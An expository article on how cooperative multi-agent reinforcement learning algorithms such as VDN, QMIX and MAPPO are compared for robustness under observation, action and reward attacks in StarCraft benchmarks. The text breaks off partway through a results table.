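# Comparative robustness testing of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms

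## What do VDN, QMIX and MAPPO learn, and what remains of them when the team acts?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning does this with several agents that act at the same time and share a single reward. Typical examples are traffic lights at neighbouring junctions, a fleet of self-driving cars and the units of one side in a computer game.

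Two families of algorithms dominate the field. Value decomposition methods, such as VDN (value decomposition networks) and QMIX, learn a team value, which estimates the reward the team can still expect, and compute it from a separate value for each agent. Multi-agent policy gradient methods, of which MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG are the best known, directly adjust each agent's rule for choosing actions along the gradient of expected team return. Robustness studies test how well these teams keep scoring under interference, and whether one family holds up better than the other. A difference could come from what each algorithm learns and how much of that the team still uses when it acts.

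### The task and the training regime

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a tuple

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

$I$ is the set of $n$ agents, $S$ is the set of environment states, and $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. When the agents take a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in state $s$, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the single reward shared by the whole team. $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor for later rewards.

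Agent $i$ never sees $s$. It has only its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The team's behaviour is the product of these separate policies:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

VDN, QMIX and MAPPO train a team's policies to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. When the team acts, no agent can consult another's observations, so if someone falsifies what one agent sees, its teammates cannot correct it. They can only react to that agent's actions, if they notice them.

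Finding the best set of policies exactly is, in the worst case, far harder than solving the same problem for a single agent that sees everything, so practical methods look for approximate solutions. One simple approach is to train a single central learner to control all the agents. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that this often produced one useful agent and one "lazy" one, because the second agent's exploration disturbed the first and lowered the team's reward. Another simple approach is to have each agent learn alone, but then its teammates' behavior keeps changing as they learn, and it receives rewards for things it did not do.

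Most current methods therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use any information, including the true state and every agent's observations and parameters. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined this regime, and he includes in it any method that learns from information the agents will lack during execution.

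### Value decomposition: VDN and QMIX

A single agent trained by Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(h, a)$ of the return that follows if it takes action $a$ after history $h$. It then acts greedily, which means that it takes the action with the highest estimate. For a team the corresponding quantity is $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, over joint histories and joint actions, and with $k$ actions per agent there are $k^n$ joint actions to compare. In VDN, Sunehag and colleagues made the team value a plain sum:

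$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

During training the team plays episodes, with some random actions mixed in for exploration, and stores them. The algorithm then draws stored episodes and adjusts all the agents' networks together, so as to shrink the squared gap between the sum and the target

$$y = R + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i', a_i')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted sum of the agents' best values at the next step. No agent has a reward of its own. The shared error flows back through the sum into each network, and this is how the agents come to divide the credit. It follows that $Q_i$ on its own is not a forecast of anything. Amato prefers to call it a utility, since only the total has to come out right.

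A sum is a rather rigid way to combine values. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the journal version of a 2018 conference paper, put a small neural network in its place, the mixer. It can be any function $f_s$ of the agents' values that obeys one restriction:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

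QMIX keeps its mixer's weights non-negative, so the team value never falls when an agent's value rises. Other networks compute those weights from the full state $s$, so the same agent value can count for more in one state than in another.

Both algorithms thereby satisfy a condition known as Individual-Global-Max:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big)$$

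The condition is that the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action. This reduces the computation needed for training, because $n$ small searches replace one search over $k^n$ combinations. After training, each agent can choose its own best action, and the team still takes the joint action with the highest learned value. QMIX's restriction is sufficient for the condition but not necessary, so QMIX cannot represent the team values of some games that meet it. QPLEX, a later member of the family, splits each value into a part that depends on the action and a part that does not, and can in principle represent every team value that meets the condition.

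### Policy gradients: MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains two kinds of network. The actor turns an agent's observations into a probability for each action. The centralised critic uses team-wide information to estimate the expected return from the current situation. The difference between how well an action turns out and the critic's estimate is called the advantage $A$. When it is positive, training makes that action more likely.

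How much more likely is the point of the algorithm. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. As Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, set it out, each actor is trained to maximise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-c, 1+c)\, A\big) + \sigma\, S(\pi_i)$$

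where clip holds the ratio between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Take $c = 0.2$ and a good action whose old probability was 0.50. The objective rises as training pushes that probability towards 0.60 and then goes flat, so nothing is gained by moving further in the same round. For a bad action the floor is 0.40. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping $c$ below 0.2, and suggest that small steps help because every agent's learning problem shifts whenever its teammates change. The last term is an entropy bonus. $S(\pi_i)$ is largest when all actions are equally likely, and the small weight $\sigma$ discourages a policy from settling on one action too early.

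The benefit of the critic's wider view seems to depend on the task. Yu and colleagues also trained a version whose critic had only local observations, and it did about as well in StarCraft battles. In five-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, the average score was 23.04 points with the centralised critic and 20.75 with the local one.

HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent PPO) keeps the clipped objective but updates the agents one after another, and each update accounts for how much the earlier agents' policies have changed. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) is older and suits continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. Each actor outputs a single action instead of probabilities, the critic takes all agents' actions as input, and training adjusts each actor to raise the critic's value. Like VDN and QMIX, MADDPG learns from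 stored experience, while MAPPO reuses only the latest batch.

### What is left when training ends

Developers discard the mixer and the critic after training because the agents don't need them to act. In both families, each agent keeps a network, often one shared by all agents that takes the agent's identity number as an extra input. In a game with a fixed list of actions, the network takes in local observations and outputs one number per action.

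Suppose two soldiers can each fire or withdraw. After VDN training, soldier 1's network outputs a value of 3.0 for firing and 1.0 for withdrawing, and soldier 2's outputs 2.0 and 1.5. A QMIX mixer might have weighted the same values by 1 for soldier 1 and 10 for soldier 2. After MAPPO training, soldier 1 fires with probability 0.9 and soldier 2 with probability 0.6.

| Soldier 1, soldier 2 | VDN: sum of values | QMIX: weights 1 and 10 | MAPPO: probability |
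|---|---|---|---|
| fire, fire | 5.0 | 23 | 0.54 |
| fire, withdraw | 4.5 | 18 | 0.36 |
| withdraw, fire | 3.0 | 21 | 0.06 |
| withdraw, withdraw | 2.5 | 16 | 0.04 |

The mixer changes which joint action ranks second but cannot change which ranks first. The team does not compute the two value columns when it acts. Each soldier compares only its own two values, so both fire, and they do so every time they have the same histories. The MAPPO team samples from the last column, so in 36% of cases soldier 1 fires while soldier 2 leaves. If each MAPPO agent instead takes its most likely action, that team also always fires.

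If an attacker alters what soldier 2 perceives so that the value of withdrawing rises by a little over 0.5 relative to firing, a greedy soldier 2 withdraws. The mixer's weights of 1 and 10 don't affect the attack, because the mixer is used only in training. At test time, an attacker faces only the agents' own networks and the rule that picks an action from their outputs. If one family is more fragile than the other when both use the same rule, the difference must come from what those networks learned in training.

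A component discarded after training can still affect how the team behaves. Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game in which agent 1 first chooses between two reward tables. In one table, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the other, the joint action B, B gives 8 and the rest give 0 or 1. VDN cannot fit the second table with a sum, and after training it estimated the reward of 8 at only 6.51, so its agents chose the safe table and received 7. QMIX learned the 8 correctly and received it. In both teams, each agent took the action it valued most, but the teams behaved differently because one had trained under a sum and the other under a mixer. This is a difference in clean performance, the score of a team that nobody is attacking, and it may or may not carry over to robustness.

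### The usual testing ground

Most of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues built on the strategy game StarCraft II (*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, 2019). SMAC consists of small battles, without the game's economy or base-building. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in script controls the enemy. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SMAC as a widely used benchmark.

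Each map is named after its armies. On 2s3z each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close quarters. On 5m_vs_6m five Marines face six. A unit can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six, so it has to move before it can fight. For each friend or enemy in sight, the agent receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. It also receives its teammates' last actions and some features of the terrain. All these values are scaled by their maximums. A teammate out of sight looks the same as a dead one. The available actions are moving in one of four directions, attacking a particular enemy, stopping, and a "no-op" reserved for dead agents. An agent has between 7 and 70 actions, depending on the map.

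The training reward is based on the damage done, plus 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for victory. It is usually scaled so that a perfect episode earns 20 (*Shapley Machine*, 2025). Researchers mostly report the win rate, the share of games in which the team destroys every enemy. A time-out counts as a defeat. Rashid and colleagues recommend pausing training at intervals to play 32 test games with exploration switched off, and reporting the median over several independent training runs.

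Without attacks, the ranking of the two families on this benchmark has changed between studies. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, VDN and QMIX clearly beat COMA, an earlier policy gradient method with a centralised critic. Yu and colleagues later tuned MAPPO and QMIX with equal effort and found MAPPO at least as good on most maps. The difference was small on 2s3z, where the median win rates were 100% for MAPPO and 95.3% for QMIX. On 6h_vs_8z, where six Hydralisks face eight Zealots, the better MAPPO variant won 88.3% and QMIX 9.4%. A robustness test on a map like that would start with MAPPO winning most games and QMIX winning so few that an attack could barely lower its win rate.

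### The attack that raised the question

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) trained a QMIX team on the map 2s3z in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented as the first study of cooperative teams under attack. The team won nearly every game without interference, but lost every game when an attacker controlled what one of its two Stalkers observed. The other four units kept their trained policies and received unaltered observations.

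The attacker first uses reinforcement learning, with the team's reward negated, to train a policy that picks the Stalker action most harmful to the team. Then, at each timestep, it searches for a change to the Stalker's observation that makes the Stalker's own network choose that action. The search uses the network's gradients, so the attacker needs access to the network's parameters. It alters two features at a time, starting with small changes and making them larger if the Stalker does not choose the harmful action.

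Under the strongest version of the attack, the average reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and the win rate from 98.9% to 0% (the paper's table gives the unattacked rate as 99.8%). The attack changed the 96 observed features, each between −1 and 1, by a total of 8.3 on average. In the replays, the Stalker left its allies at the start, stayed away until they were nearly defeated, and then moved towards the enemy and was killed.

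Lin and colleagues also took direct control of the Stalker, with no tampering with observations, to see how much harm different choices of action could do:

| How the Stalker's action was chosen | Team win rate |
|---|---|
| Normal play | 99.8% |
| At random | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value according to the mixer | 1.4% |
| Lowest value in the Stalker's own network | 1.0% |
| Learned harmful policy | 0% |

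The second row makes the headline result less striking. On 2s3z, where the armies are equal, a team with one of its five units acting at random already loses almost every game, so a large part of the collapse reflects how little room for error the map leaves. The third row concerns the mixer, which is discarded after training. An attacker who has kept a copy can use it to plan, but here that worked no better than using the Stalker's own network. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the mixer having learned only from agents that choose their best actions, so that it misjudges what happens when one of them does not.

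The size of the permitted changes also mattered a good deal. With the step fixed at 0.1, the team still won 81% of its games under the attack that aimed at the learned harmful actions, because it was hard to make the Stalker's network choose those actions. The team won only 2% under the cruder attack, which aimed at the Stalker's own lowest-valued action.

These results cover only QMIX on a single map, and Lin and colleagues do not state how many separately trained teams they attacked. They did not run the same attack on VDN or MAPPO teams, so there is no result to compare with QMIX's fall to 0%. A MAPPO team that lost one of its two Stalkers to the same attack might have done just as badly.

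## When do two algorithms face the same attack?

To compare a MAPPO result with Lin and colleagues' QMIX result, a researcher must attack both teams in the same way. Running the same attack code on both may not be enough, because a gradient attack uses the outputs of an agent's network, and those outputs mean different things in the two algorithms. The agents may also use different rules to turn the outputs into actions.

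### The choices in a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can change, in which agents, when, by how much and with what knowledge. Six choices define most of the tests in this field:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Channel | observations, actions, rewards during training, or the environment itself |
| Scope | one agent, or the whole team |
| Knowledge | full access to the agents' networks (white-box), or only the chance to run them and watch (black-box) |
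| Budget | the size of each change, or the share of actions or rewards the attacker may replace |
| Timing | every step, or selected steps |
| Method | random; greedy, which does the most harm at the current step; or learned, which does the most harm over an episode |

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an attack on observations for a single agent. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false one from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from $s$. Without $B(s)$, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could show the agent anything. In a team, the same definition applies to each attacked agent's observation.

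An attack budget must specify how change is measured as well as how much is allowed. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked programs that play Atari video games. In some tests they limited the change to each pixel, and in others the sum of the changes across all pixels. With a limit on the sum, the best perturbation in Pong was a false ball drawn below the real one. One kind of limit cannot be converted into the other. Lin and colleagues' attack used an average total change of 8.3. A limit of 0.05 on each of the Stalker's 96 features would allow a total of only 4.8, but it would let the attacker shift every feature at once.

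What the attacker knows about each victim can also bias a comparison. An attacker without access to the victim's network can train a stand-in on the same task, use it to compute false observations, and show them to the victim. Huang and colleagues found this less effective than attacking with direct access, and less effective still when the stand-in was trained with a different algorithm from the victim's. If a study computed every attack on a QMIX stand-in, it would probably make MAPPO look more robust than it is.

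The timing of an attack matters because attacks at many steps have no effect. In Pong, for example, a false image does the agent no harm while the ball is far from the paddle. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. On five Atari games, this reduced reward as much as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks.

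### The standard tests

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the cheapest observation attack. Let $o$ be an observation and $L$ a quantity the attacker wants to raise. Changing entry $j$ by a small amount $\eta_j$ changes $L$ by roughly $\eta_j\, \partial L / \partial o_j$. If no entry may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the best move under this approximation is to shift every entry by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $L$:

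$$\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_o L)$$

$L$ then rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The attacker computes one gradient per step and shows $\tilde{o}$ to the agent.

Studies choose $L$ differently. Huang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the agent's preferred action has a low probability. So do Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*. MARLSafe, a test framework that Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) present in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead pushes down the network's output for the preferred action $a^*$:

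$$\tilde{o} = o - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o Q(o, a^*)\big)$$

Here $Q$ stands for the output of the agent's network, whether QMIX or MAPPO trained it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a third approach, a greedy attack that searches the permitted observations for the one that moves the action probabilities furthest from their original values, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

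A learned observation attacker plans ahead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, train one as follows:

1. Freeze the victim's policy and treat it as part of the environment.
2. At each step, give the true state to the attacker's network, which outputs a change $\Delta$.
3. Trim the result so that it stays within the budget, and let the victim act on it.
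4. Give the attacker the reward $-r$ whenever the victim earns $r$, and update the attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training an attacker requires no gradients from the victim. If the victim acts on the current state alone, finding the best attacker is an ordinary single-agent decision problem, and that attacker lowers the victim's score as far as the attack budget allows. A trained network only approximates the best attacker, so the victim's true worst-case score may be lower than the test shows. StarCraft agents usually also carry a memory of earlier observations, so the guarantee holds for them only if the attacker sees that memory too. In the team version, which Guo and colleagues used against QMIX in 2023, the attacker sends each agent a separate false observation.

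A traitor is a team member whose actions the attacker chooses so as to make the team fail. As Lin and colleagues did for the Stalker, the attacker trains the traitor's policy $\pi'$ on the negated team reward while the teammates' policies stay fixed:

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (-r_t)\Big]$$

In MARLSafe the traitor sees only what its unit would normally see. An observation attack on one agent can harm the team only through that agent's actions, so an attacker with the same information as the traitor can never do more damage than the best possible traitor. The traitor test measures how well the teammates cope with a bad partner, while the result of an observation attack also depends on how easily the victim's network is fooled.

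Li and colleagues use a softer action attack, in which the agent follows a bad policy $\pi'$ only part of the time:

$$\tilde{\pi} = \varepsilon\, \pi' + (1 - \varepsilon)\, \pi$$

In this formula $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not the size of a change to an observation. The bad policy $\pi'$ may be random, greedy or learned. Li and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 when they attack all agents and 0.2 when they attack one, though their appendix gives the learned single-agent attacker full control. The all-agent attack gets harsher as teams grow. At least one agent follows $\pi'$ in 41% of steps with five agents and in 98% with 38, the number in their largest power-grid task.

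Reward sign-flipping happens during training and is a form of reward poisoning. In each training episode, MARLSafe finds the threshold $r_{thresh}$ above which the largest $k\%$ of rewards lie, and reverses those:

$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } r \le r_{thresh} \\ -r & \text{if } r > r_{thresh} \end{cases}$$

At $k = 0$ training is normal, and at $k = 100$ the team learns to minimise its reward. Even a small $k$ can change the total reward substantially. If a ten-step episode earns 20 points, 8 of them in a single step, flipping the sign of that step's reward reduces the apparent total to 4. The same $k$ may also expose the two algorithms to different amounts of corruption, because QMIX replays stored episodes many times while MAPPO discards each batch after a few updates.

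Environment tests change the task's parameters. Li and colleagues draw 50 settings at random from fixed ranges of parameters such as mass or speed, run the team once in each setting, and report the worst result. A few of their parameters, such as the reward for a collision between quadrotors, affect only the scoring, so a team's score can change while its behaviour stays the same.

### Values, logits and the rule for acting

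A QMIX agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value. A MAPPO agent uses a softmax function to convert scores, called logits, into action probabilities, and may then sample an action or choose the most probable one.

Suppose that both agents have two actions. The QMIX agent values its preferred action 0.2 above the other, and the absolute entries of this gap's gradient sum to 5. FGSM can shrink the gap by $5\varepsilon$, so the gap closes at $\varepsilon = 0.2/5 = 0.04$. The MAPPO agent has a logit gap of 2 with a gradient sum of 25, and its gap closes at $\varepsilon = 2/25 = 0.08$. On this count the MAPPO agent is twice as hard to turn. But if it samples, it already picks the second action with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, or 12% of the time, before anyone attacks. The percentages below are how often each agent takes its second action:

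| $\varepsilon$ | Value gap | QMIX, greedy | Logit gap | MAPPO, greedy | MAPPO, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% | 2.0 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0% | 1.5 | 0% | 18% |
| 0.06 | −0.1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0% | 38% |
| 0.10 | −0.3 | 100% | −0.5 | 100% | 62% |

The sampling agent makes the most mistakes at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ but the fewest at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, so a study that tested only $\varepsilon = 0.02$ would miss this reversal. The two MAPPO columns come from the same network, so they differ only because of the rule for choosing actions.

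The ratio of gap to gradient sum can be compared between the two agents because it is measured in units of the observation, but the gaps themselves, 0.2 and 2, cannot. Multiplying all the QMIX agent's values by ten would raise its gap to 2, equal to MAPPO's, without changing which actions it chooses. The gradient sum would rise to 50, so the gap would still close at a perturbation of 0.04. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, separates attacks with a fixed budget from attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that works. The second kind directly estimates the perturbation needed to close the gap. Even then, the action may flip at a moment when this does not reduce the reward.

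Rescaling the values leaves the agent unchanged, but it can change the attacker. A greedy policy jumps from one action to another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the cross-entropy version of FGSM has nothing to work with. Huang and colleagues met this problem with DQN, the single-agent deep Q-learning method that QMIX's agent networks follow. They passed the values through a softmax for the purpose of the attack, while the agent went on acting greedily. If $z_k$ is the output for action $k$, $p_k$ its softmax probability and $T$ the softmax temperature, the gradient is

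$$\nabla_o L = \frac{1}{T} \sum_k p_k \,(\nabla_o z_k - \nabla_o z_{a^*})$$

With two actions, only one term of the sum is non-zero and $T$ does not affect its sign. With more actions, as in StarCraft, $T$ determines how much weight each rival action receives, so changing it may change the direction in which FGSM perturbs the observation. Huang and colleagues set $T$ to 1, which is natural for a policy trained with a softmax but arbitrary for action values. Multiplying the values by ten has the same effect on the attack's direction as lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1.

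The rule that Lin, Hong and colleagues used to time their attacks has the same weakness. For a policy gradient agent, it subtracts the lowest action probability from the highest. For DQN, it first converts the action values to probabilities with a softmax, and the attacker again picks the temperature. If a DQN agent's two actions have values of 3.0 and 1.0, the difference in probability is 0.76 at $T = 1$ and 0.10 at $T = 10$, so a threshold of 0.5 triggers an attack only at $T = 1$. Comparing both agents at the same number of attacked steps would avoid the problem.

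MARLSafe's formula needs no temperature, but it may waste part of its budget on QMIX. When Lin and colleagues plotted the gradients of their QMIX Stalker, a given feature often moved the values of all actions in the same direction. This makes sense, since low health is bad for the agent whatever it does next. Lowering the best action's value then lowers the other values too, so the gap hardly changes. There is no similar reason for MAPPO's logits to move together, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change any probability. If this difference holds generally, the formula is a weaker test of QMIX than of MAPPO.

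The KL attack has a related difficulty with MADDPG. For a policy that draws continuous actions from a bell curve of fixed spread, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the average actions before and after the attack, scaled by that spread. A MADDPG actor outputs a single action with no spread, so the tester must invent one or use another measure of distance. Li and colleagues' greedy action attack also works differently on different algorithms. It picks the action with the lowest Q-value when a Q-function is available and the least probable action otherwise. An attacker of MADDPG can therefore use the critic to estimate how harmful each action is. MAPPO's critic rates only situations, so its attacker has to assume that rare actions are harmful.

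Making MAPPO act greedily during a test isolates what the networks learned, but it may also remove some real protection. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that in some problems, under the strongest observation attack, every deterministic policy does worse than a certain random policy in at least one state. In their three-state example, an attacker who swaps the states the agent observes reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero. An agent acting at random is unaffected because it ignores its observations, though it does poorly when there is no attack. Reporting MAPPO's scores with both greedy and sampled actions would separate the effect of the networks from that of the rule for choosing actions.

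Comparing how far the action probabilities can move is not a reliable substitute for running the attack. The same paper bounds the loss of reward by a constant times the largest such movement. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is 19,802 times the largest single reward, but an agent can lose at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore uninformative once the probabilities can shift by about one percentage point, and for a greedy agent any flipped action is a shift of 100 percentage points.

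### The attacker's own algorithm

Learned attackers avoid most of the problems with values and logits, but researchers still have to choose the algorithm that trains them. In one test in their 2023 study, Guo and colleagues attacked QMIX with observation changes learned by MAPPO. In another, they trained a second QMIX network to choose the harmful action, then used FGSM to alter the observation so that the victim would take that action.

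In a comparison, it would be a mistake to train each traitor with the victim's own algorithm, even though the code is already there. Suppose a researcher uses QMIX to train traitors against QMIX teams and MAPPO to train traitors against MAPPO teams, on a map where MAPPO learns much better. The MAPPO team would face the more skilful traitor and might lose more games for that reason alone. MARLSafe avoids this by training every traitor with the same method, a version of DQN with memory.

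Training attackers with the same method still does not guarantee that they will be equally skilled. The victim team is part of the traitor's training problem, and a team that samples its actions makes training noisier. Training can also fail in one run and succeed in the next. A researcher can guard against this by training several attackers against each team, using more than one algorithm and different seeds, and counting only the most damaging one. Both teams' attackers would need the same number of attempts and the same training time.

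### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

An attack may do little damage because no harmful observation exists within the budget, or because the attacker failed to find one. Gradient masking makes the second case more likely. When a network's gradients are masked, they are too small or too erratic to guide an attacker to the harmful inputs that exist. A designer can introduce masking even by accident. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), defences that mask gradients exploit weaknesses in some attacks without removing the harmful inputs, and masking is a matter of degree.

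There is some reason to suspect policy gradients of it. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers in two ways, by ordinary supervised learning and by a policy gradient with random exploration. They then attacked both with PGD, which repeats small gradient steps within a budget, and with several other methods. These are the percentages of pictures that a six-layer network still classified correctly:

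| Attack | Supervised | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| PGD | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| APGD-CE, a PGD variant that adapts its steps | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Square, a random search without gradients | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Pictures altered to fool the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 |

The budgets differ between rows, so only the two columns within a row are comparable. Under PGD, the network trained with the policy gradient was eleven times as accurate as the supervised network, but under the other attack methods it had almost no advantage. Zou and colleagues attribute the PGD result to the gradients. Successive attack steps pointed in similar directions in the supervised network. In the policy-gradient network, their directions were inconsistent or even opposite, and the gradients were about a sixth as large.

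These figures come from image classification rather than StarCraft, and supervised learning differs from Q-learning, so they cannot settle whether MAPPO masks its gradients more than QMIX does. They are still a good reason to distrust a MAPPO team's robustness to FGSM until a gradient-free attack confirms it. The learned observation attacker is the obvious choice because it only needs to run the victim. Gradient masking would be suspected if a gradient-free attack did more damage than a gradient attack with the same budget and full access to the network.

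Masking can also affect value-based agents. If the top two action values differ by 200 or more, softmax gives the second action a probability so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient is then also zero, and FGSM leaves the observation unchanged. StarCraft rewards are usually scaled to total 20, which keeps values well below this level, but tasks with larger rewards may reach it.

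The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs for the particular victim. Lin and colleagues' work on a QMIX team shows how much this can matter. Plain FGSM did less harm than a Stalker acting at random, so QMIX would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. It took a search adapted to a few dozen features and to values that move together to reduce the win rate to zero.

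Adapting the attack to each algorithm conflicts with using an identical attack on all of them. If an attack is refined on QMIX and then run unchanged on MAPPO, both teams face the same code, but only the QMIX team faces an attacker who has studied it. It seems fairer to hold the attacker's limits constant (budget, access, number of trial games and computing time) and let the attacker do as much damage as possible to each team within them.

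### Scores

Let $J_0$ be a team's clean score, measured as a win rate or an average reward, and let $J_a$ be its score under attack $a$. For example, a hypothetical team might win 90% of its games without an attack, 54% under random noise, 36% under FGSM and 18% with a traitor.

| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked score | $J_a$ | 36% under FGSM |
| Absolute drop | $J_0 - J_a$ | 54 points under FGSM |
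| Share of clean performance retained | $J_a / J_0$ | 40% under FGSM |
| Worst case over attacks | $\min_a J_a$ | 18% |

These scores can rank the same two teams differently. The share retained makes sense only when scores are positive. In a traffic task where rewards are penalties for delay, a team that falls from −100 to −200 would count as retaining 200% of its score. Results also depend on whether performance is measured by reward or by wins. Under Lin and colleagues' strongest attack, the QMIX team kept 47% of its reward but won no games.

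Li and colleagues define robustness as the expected return of a fixed policy over a distribution of disturbances, each of which lasts for the whole episode. They define resilience as the return when an episode starts in the state a disturbance left behind and continues without further disturbance, so a team can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

The worst result across attacks is closest to what a user of the system would want to know, but it is also the most sensitive to luck. MARLSafe plays 32 games per test, so for a team whose true win rate is 50%, the standard error is nearly 9 percentage points. If six equally strong attacks each get 32 games, the lowest of the six results will on average be about 39%. A team that faces six attacks will therefore look more fragile than one that faces two, even if all the attacks are equally strong. Giving both teams the same number of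 attacks corrects most of this bias, and replaying the most damaging attack on new games removes the rest.

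## What did the first direct test of QMIX and MAPPO find?

Guo and colleagues presented MARLSafe at a computer vision workshop in June 2022 as the first framework to test cooperative teams through their observations, actions and rewards. They ran all three attacks on both QMIX and MAPPO. MAPPO did much better than QMIX when its agents received false observations. The other two attacks defeated both algorithms so thoroughly that the results show almost nothing about which is more robust. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) calls the test comprehensive, which seems too strong because it covered only two algorithms on two maps.

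### The set-up

Guo and colleagues took both algorithms from EPyMARL, an open-source code library. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues built it for *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) by adding five policy gradient methods, including MAPPO, to an older library that already had VDN and QMIX. Using one library removes many accidental differences between implementations, but the two algorithms may still have run with different settings. Guo and colleagues write that they kept EPyMARL's settings. For StarCraft, Papoudakis and colleagues list 128 hidden units for the QMIX agent's network and 64 for the MAPPO agent's. Under these settings, QMIX agents take a random action 5% of the time during tests, while MAPPO agents sample from their action probabilities. If MARLSafe used these values, at least one of five QMIX agents acted at random in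 about 23% of steps.

The first map was 2s3z. The second, 11m, has eleven Marines on each side. Guo and colleagues made it by adding a Marine to the weaker army of a standard map, 10m_vs_11m. Samvelyan and colleagues ask researchers not to alter SMAC's maps, because altered maps make results hard to compare across papers, but there was a good reason for this change. When one Marine becomes a traitor, ten loyal ones still face eleven enemies, as on the standard map.

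The three attacks were:

- **False observations.** FGSM could shift each observed feature by up to 0.05. This could misstate an enemy's health by 5% of its full value, or its distance by 5% of the sight range. Guo and colleagues seem to have attacked every agent, though they do not say so outright.
- **Poisoned rewards.** In every training episode, the attacker reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards.
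- **A traitor.** The attacker controlled one unit, a Stalker on 2s3z and a Marine on 11m, and trained it with a recurrent Q-network. The traitor earned reward when its allies took damage, died or lost the game, and lost reward when the enemy did.

Each team played 32 games per test, so the published percentages convert exactly into wins:

| Attack | Map | QMIX wins | MAPPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
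| None | 2s3z | 31 (96.88%) | 32 (100%) |
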